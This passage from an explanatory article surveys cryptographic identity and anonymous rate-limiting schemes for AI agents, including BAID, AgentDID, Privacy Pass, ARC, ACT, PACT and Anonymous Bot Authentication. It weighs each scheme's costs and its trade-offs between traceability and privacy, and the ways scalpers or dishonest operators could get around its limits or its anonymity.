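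A BAID agent produces zero-knowledge proofs of several facts. The first covers the user's face: software reduces a camera image to 128 numbers and proves that they are close enough to a stored set, without revealing either set. Another proof shows that the agent's settings match a version registered on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Further proofs show that each step of the agent's work followed the registered program, and that replies from an outside language model came from the company that runs it.

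Lin and colleagues measured the prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory:

| What the agent proves | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's face matches | 15 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 kilobytes |
| The settings match | 31 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 kilobytes |
| Step 1 followed the program | 40 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 kilobytes |
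| Step 2 followed the program | 38 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 kilobytes |
| Step 3 followed the program | 38 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 kilobytes |

The proofs grow because each one also covers everything before it. A seller could check them almost instantly, but at this rate a twenty-step purchase would take about 13 minutes to prove. That delay might be acceptable for a large money transfer, but not for concert tickets that sell out in ten minutes.

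BAID keeps a user's name off the blockchain by registering her through a zero-knowledge version of the identity check that banks perform. But anybody can look up her user identifier on the blockchain, along with a list of the agents bound to it. The identifier is therefore a permanent public pseudonym that covers all her agents. If one of them gives a shop her delivery address, the shop can connect her name with the others. An investigator without such a clue would presumably have to ask the institution that checked her identity for her name.

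Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, tested a simpler system on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain. The person or company in charge of an agent creates an identifier for it without a central registrar and registers the identifier on the blockchain. Other agents can look up the agent's public keys and check credentials about its model, tools and abilities. They can also test whether it is currently working properly, for instance by asking it to summarise a text and call a particular tool.

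Registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average Ethereum prices for the year to November 2025. Checking an agent's identity took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The full protocol took about 13.5 seconds, both for a single pair of agents and for fifty pairs running it at once.

At the same prices, the computation Lin and colleagues report for BAID would cost about $6 to register a user and nearly $8 for each agent. Few people would pay $8, or even 88 cents, to give an agent a new identity for every errand. So they would keep one agent and one identifier for a long time, and services could link everything the agent did. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work and warn that repeated checks could reveal sensitive patterns in an agent's behaviour.

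*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with much the same weakness. An agent would carry a credential, signed by its owner, that states what the agent may do and for how long. For example, Alice could authorise her agent to trade up to $50,000 until a certain date, and could cancel this permission early.

The agent can withhold most of its attributes, but everything it discloses comes with its unique identifier. This kind of selective disclosure conceals details about the agent but doesn't stop others from tracking it. In one example, an agent uses the same identifier on a financial platform and in a supply chain, so the two could match their records. In another, an auditor receives the identifiers of both the agent and its owner. Zero-knowledge proofs are optional in the framework.

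### Traceability and surveillance

The legal case for traceable agents draws on agency law, which determines when one person must answer for what another does on their behalf. South and colleagues emphasise the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a person can be liable for something she never authorised if it reasonably appeared to others that she had. This lets people do business with a representative without investigating every claim of authority. It is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, and a signed delegation would give them better evidence than appearances.

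In one case that South and colleagues discuss, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own website. That customer knew which company to pursue, but the people who bought tickets from Alice's agent may know only the agent's identifier. A rule that makes Alice liable does not help them until somebody can find her.

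Chan and colleagues add that people may be more willing to deal with agents if they can get redress, just as identity checks on drivers reassure ride-hailing passengers. They also mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with AI and streaming it from fake accounts. This example supports the case for names less than it seems to, because a limit on accounts per person would have made the fraud much harder, and a personhood credential can enforce such a limit without revealing who anyone is.

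*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also sets out the main objection, which is that reducing anonymity, or even threatening to, could expose people to harassment at home, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. If an employee asked an agent to send evidence of wrongdoing to a journalist, for example, the employer's lawyers would have an obvious reason to demand the employee's name from any intermediary that could identify them.

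Adler and colleagues warn that people may also keep quiet because they fear being identified, whether or not the system allows it. They cite the US Supreme Court, which called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". They also point to a proposal by two Chinese government bodies for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities.

One reply is to require identity binding only where the danger justifies it. Chan and colleagues say that identity binding may not suit every use of agents and that confidentiality rules should be proportionate. Under such a rule, the employee's agent could contact the journalist without any link to a name.

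This choice may not remain free, however. Adler and colleagues expect that once trustworthy people can easily verify their agents, others will grow suspicious of unverified ones. They see this as an advantage, because services could then learn something useful from a voluntary scheme. But the employee would feel pressure to take part. That pressure would do much less harm if services asked for a personhood credential rather than a recoverable name.

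Another reply is that victims often need compensation more than a name. Chan and colleagues note that an agent could be bound to parties other than its user, such as an insurance company that accepts responsibility for some of its actions. The three ticket buyers could then claim from the insurer without learning who Alice is. The insurer would probably know her name, so it would need the same access rules as any other intermediary.

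When fraud is deliberate and the police want to stop the person behind it, they need a name, and insurance is no substitute. But deliberate fraudsters are the hardest to bind to their agents. The *Visibility* paper points out that a malicious user can run a downloadable agent on private hardware to avoid detection. A fraudster could also use a borrowed or stolen credential. Compulsory binding would therefore work best on people like Alice, who use ordinary services and make honest mistakes.

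For many purchases, a payment company already knows the buyer's name, and a court can order the company to disclose it. A second register of names would create another target for thieves and add little accountability. The case for a register is stronger when an agent can do harm without paying for anything, such as by making scam calls.

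## Rate limits and blocking for agents that stay anonymous

A website that receives too many requests from one sender has to slow that sender down or block it. It doesn't need to know the sender's name, but it does need to tell senders apart, and agents make that harder. Alice's agent runs on its deployer's servers alongside the agents of thousands of other users. They share a small range of internet addresses and run the same software, so the ticket seller can hardly tell them apart. If another user's agent floods the site with requests, the seller's easiest defence is to block everything from that deployer, which also stops Alice from buying tickets.

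In *Anonymous credentials: rate-limiting bots and agents without compromising privacy*, Meunier and Faz-Hernández (2025), engineers at the web security company Cloudflare, look for a way to let a site limit or block a single user of a platform without identifying that user or tracking them from one request to the next.

### Web Bot Auth

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for bots (automated visitors to websites) to identify themselves. According to the IETF's *WG Action* notice, a bot's operator may want to prove that the bot belongs to a particular company or developer, or is part of a particular product.

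The agent signs each request with a private key and names a web address where its operator publishes the matching public keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can log, limit or block requests that name that address. In the group's September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) explain that a valid signature shows only that the signer had a private key matching one of the published keys. It does not show who runs the agent or whether it is harmless, and an operator with a bad record can set up a new address.

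Web Bot Auth would let the seller tell the deployer's agents from impostors, but not Alice from the user who is flooding the site. A separate address for each user would solve this, but it would give Alice the same lasting name on every website. Meunier and Faz-Hernández consider that an unacceptable privacy risk, and the draft leaves both human users and anonymous authentication out of its scope.

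### Single-use tokens

Privacy Pass, which relies on blind signatures, can limit individual users without naming them. On an agent platform it would work like this:

1. Alice logs in to her deployer, which acts as the attester. The attester vouches for users and limits how many tokens each can collect, for instance 100 an hour.
2. Her software picks a random 32-byte number, blinds it and sends it to the issuer. This number is the nullifier.
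3. The issuer signs the blinded number, and her software removes the blinding. The nullifier and its signature together form one token.
4. Her agent attaches the token to a request. The site checks the signature and makes sure it has not seen that nullifier before.

A site that sees a repeated nullifier learns that somebody is using a token twice, but not who. The deployer has a reason to limit tokens strictly, because an issuer can stop trusting an attester that allows too many. For the concert, the issuer could reserve one signing key for that event, and the deployer could let each user collect four tokens.

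Meunier and Faz-Hernández find three faults in this scheme. With 2048-bit RSA, the blinded number and the signature take 256 bytes each, so issuing tokens adds about 0.5 kilobytes per request, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. A token is safe to use at only one site, because two sites that received the same token could link the visits. Nobody can cancel a token once the issuer has signed it, so a site that detects an attack can refuse that one request, but the attacker still has the rest of the batch.

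### Credentials that keep count

Two newer designs give the user one reusable credential. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer sets a limit, and the user's software makes its own single-use tokens up to that limit. The software ties each token to a site only when it uses the token, so the user gets the full limit at every site and no two sites can match their tokens. With a limit of four, Alice's agent could buy four single tickets from the seller, even all at once.

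An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a counter hidden from the seller. Each time Alice's agent uses the token, the seller takes it back and issues a new one with a lower count and a fresh nullifier. The agent proves in zero knowledge that enough credit remains, because a seller that could see the counter could give Alice an unusual number and recognise her by it later.

Suppose the counter starts at 4 and the agent buys two tickets. It has to prove that 4 − 2 is not negative. It writes the result in binary, 010, and proves that each of the three hidden digits is 0 or 1 and that 4×0 + 2×1 + 1×0 equals the hidden balance minus 2. If it later tried to buy three more, it would need digits with a weighted sum of −1, which no combination of zeros and ones can produce. The seller learns that the buyer had enough credit, but not how much was left. When the agent returns for the last two tickets,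 the seller can't tell that it has bought before, whereas a site-specific pseudonym would have linked the two purchases.

Meunier and Faz-Hernández measured what each scheme costs. Multiplied out for 1,000 requests, their figures give these totals:

| Scheme | Data to issue | Data to use | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA signatures | 512 kilobytes | 300 kilobytes | 2.7 seconds |
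| Privacy Pass with a faster method that only the key holder can check | 64 kilobytes | 96 kilobytes | 0.16 seconds |
| ARC | 0.7 kilobytes | 288 kilobytes | 0.74 seconds |
| ACT | 0.3 kilobytes | 2,008 kilobytes | 1.8 seconds |

An ACT takes almost no data to issue, but each use includes a proof about the counter, so in total it needs more data than the RSA tokens it would replace. The two engineers accept that the case for the new credentials therefore depends mostly on what they can do that single-use tokens cannot. Both credentials also require the site to hold the issuer's secret key, so one issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

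### Blocking someone the site cannot recognise

A server can't block a malicious user with an ARC alone, because the user can always keep using it up to the limit. Meunier and Faz-Hernández suggest pairing it with a Privacy Pass token that the server replaces after each successful request. To block the user, the server withholds the next token. But the agent then has to finish with one site before it can approach another, and a user blocked by one site loses access to all of them. The server also has to judge from a single request whether to block the user, although an attack may become visible only over many requests.

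The second suggestion deals with these problems better. The agent uses an ARC once at each site and receives an ACT in return. The site deducts little or no credit for ordinary requests and a lot for suspicious ones, so an attacker runs out quickly. If the site is confident it is under attack, it can keep the credential and return nothing.

This works only for misbehaviour that the site notices while it has the credential. In the earlier case of the three undelivered tickets, the seller has already given Alice's agent a new credential by the time the buyers complain, and cannot find it. The seller could hold all credentials until after the concert, but then no customer could make a second purchase in the meantime. It cannot shut out a particular buyer later, because unlinkability prevents it from recognising that buyer.

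### PACT and the objection to device attestation

Someone still has to stop one person from collecting a hundred credentials. Apple does this with device attestation, in which hardware inside a phone or computer proves what software the device is running. Since 2022, its Private Access Tokens system has used this proof to give users a limited supply of Privacy Pass tokens.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, objected to this approach in June 2026 when it proposed Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Mozilla credited Apple's system with protecting privacy and showing that rate limits work. However, the tokens require the manufacturer to have ultimate control over the user's device. If many sites demanded them, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have gone further by telling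 sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, so sites could have refused any new browser. Agents on rented servers would also have trouble getting access, since they don't run on a phone or laptop that a manufacturer can vouch for.

Mozilla argues that a rate limit only needs something that an attacker cannot cheaply get in large numbers, such as phone numbers or paid subscriptions. A company that already knows its customers, such as a VPN provider, could vouch for them in a signed statement. Mozilla calls the company an anchor and the statement an endorsement. A moderator, usually the website itself, accepts the endorsement and issues a credential with a counter. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

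Alice's agent could carry her own credential, and she would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Or the agent's deployer could run an anchor for its agents, and each site would decide whether to accept that anchor.

Cloudflare announced PACT on 22 June 2026 together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. It was not yet in use at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), written for the IETF by employees of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, describes the underlying system.

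### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the same parts to bots. They want to keep sites from discriminating against individual bots, which is easy when every bot has to identify itself. Their design has four steps:

1. A bot registers with an anchor and shows that it meets the anchor's policy. It might have to belong to a registered company, own a domain name or pay $100. The anchor signs an endorsement.
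2. At a new site, the bot proves in zero knowledge that it holds an endorsement from an anchor the moderator accepts. It also sends a nullifier.
3. If the nullifier is new, the moderator issues an ACT with a usage limit. Every client of the same anchor gets the same limit.
4. The bot uses this credential for its later requests.

The proof in the second step is slow because it has to work with an ordinary signed endorsement. The bot makes it once per site and then relies on the cheaper credential. In outline, the nullifier is

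`nullifier = F(secret, moderator's domain, time window)`

where F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. This resembles the site-specific pseudonym that Kalos and Bernstein compute, except that it changes with each time window. A bot that asks the same moderator for a second credential within the window has to send the same nullifier again, so the moderator can refuse. At another site the value is different.

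The underlying drafts do not quite provide this yet. In the companion draft *MoLE Protocols*, the nullifier depends only on the secret and the time window. Rescorla and Barnes point out that this may prevent a bot from using one endorsement at several sites. If a bot did so within one window, the sites would all receive the same nullifier and could link its visits.

The length of the window affects how many tickets Alice's agent can buy. If the window lasts a day and the tickets are on sale for a week, the agent can collect a new credential each day and buy 28 tickets in total. Similarly, a moderator that records an agent's credential to block it can keep the agent out only until the next window, unless the anchor withdraws its endorsement. The moderator cannot tell the anchor which client's endorsement to withdraw.

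Rescorla and Barnes say their system lets a site limit each bot's requests, treat bots differently from humans, and admit only bots that meet some condition, such as belonging to a non-profit or taking part in a payment scheme. In general, the site cannot keep a list of particular bots to admit or refuse, or audit what an individual bot has done. Patterns of abuse such as trying stolen passwords also become harder to spot. They chose these limits deliberately. A site could recover some control by using many anchors with narrow policies, but each anchor would then have fewer clients for a bot to hide among.

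The draft is at an early stage and, by its own account, has had little security analysis. The first version was published on 8 April 2026, and the current one, published on 19 July, expires on 20 January 2027. Web Bot Auth is further along, since an IETF working group has adopted it. Sites that want to tell agents apart in the near future will therefore probably ask them to name their platforms.

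### Getting around the limits

If registration is cheap, a scalper can register many times. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total number of requests as X × E, where X is the number of requests a user can make on one credential before losing it and E is the number of endorsements the user holds. With four tickets per credential and five endorsements, a scalper gets twenty tickets. Even a $100 registration fee would not help much if the scalper made $50 on each ticket, because the four tickets from each credential would bring in $200.

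Schlesinger and colleagues advise moderators to choose anchors that cover their honest users while leaving each user with few endorsements. A moderator can also stop trusting a careless anchor, but the system hides which anchors are careless. Mozilla suggests that clients send the encrypted name of their anchor, so several servers can jointly calculate how much abuse comes through each anchor without learning any individual client's anchor. The MoLE architecture draft has only a placeholder for this. Until a moderator has these figures, it has to set the starting limit low enough for the weakest anchor it accepts.

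Users can also pool their allowances. If Bob doesn't want to see the concert, his agent can buy four tickets for Alice. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that clients with different interests can together exceed a limit, and they offer no cryptographic remedy. Sites can still use other signals, such as IP addresses. A deployer could pool allowances on a larger scale by using those of its idle users for one heavy customer.

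### Getting around the anonymity

Alice's anonymity set is everyone with an endorsement from her anchor or, if the system hides the anchor, from any anchor on the moderator's list. To keep the set from being too small, Schlesinger and colleagues propose that software makers program clients not to use an endorsement until enough people hold one. Shorter time windows shrink the set, because it includes only people with endorsements from the same window. A dishonest moderator could make the set look larger by adding anchors that don't exist, which *MoLE Protocols* lists as an unsolved problem.

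A malicious anchor could sign Alice's endorsement with a key that it uses for nobody else. If it also runs a website, that site can ask visitors for a proof under this key, which only Alice's agent can give. A site can also narrow down a visitor's anchor by changing which anchors it accepts. Rescorla and Barnes say that public records of keys may help detect such tricks, since every client could check that it sees the same keys as everyone else. Schlesinger and colleagues recommend similar checks or, as a weaker alternative, limits on how often clients accept new settings. They have not yet worked out how a client can check a moderator's settings without revealing itself.

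The credential does not hide Alice's internet address either. If her agent runs on her home computer, the seller can recognise the address on each visit. On the deployer's servers she shares addresses with other users, which hides her among them but may reveal the deployer even when the proof conceals the anchor. Timing can also reveal information. If her agent has to collect a credential before it can answer a moderator's request for one, the delay suggests that it is showing the credential just issued. A dishonest moderator can make the delay easier to spot by issuing the credential slowly. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest a time limit, after which the agent would not answer with the new credential. They also advise against fetching an endorsement only when a moderator asks for one. The anchor may know who Alice is, and comparing the times could link her to the visit.
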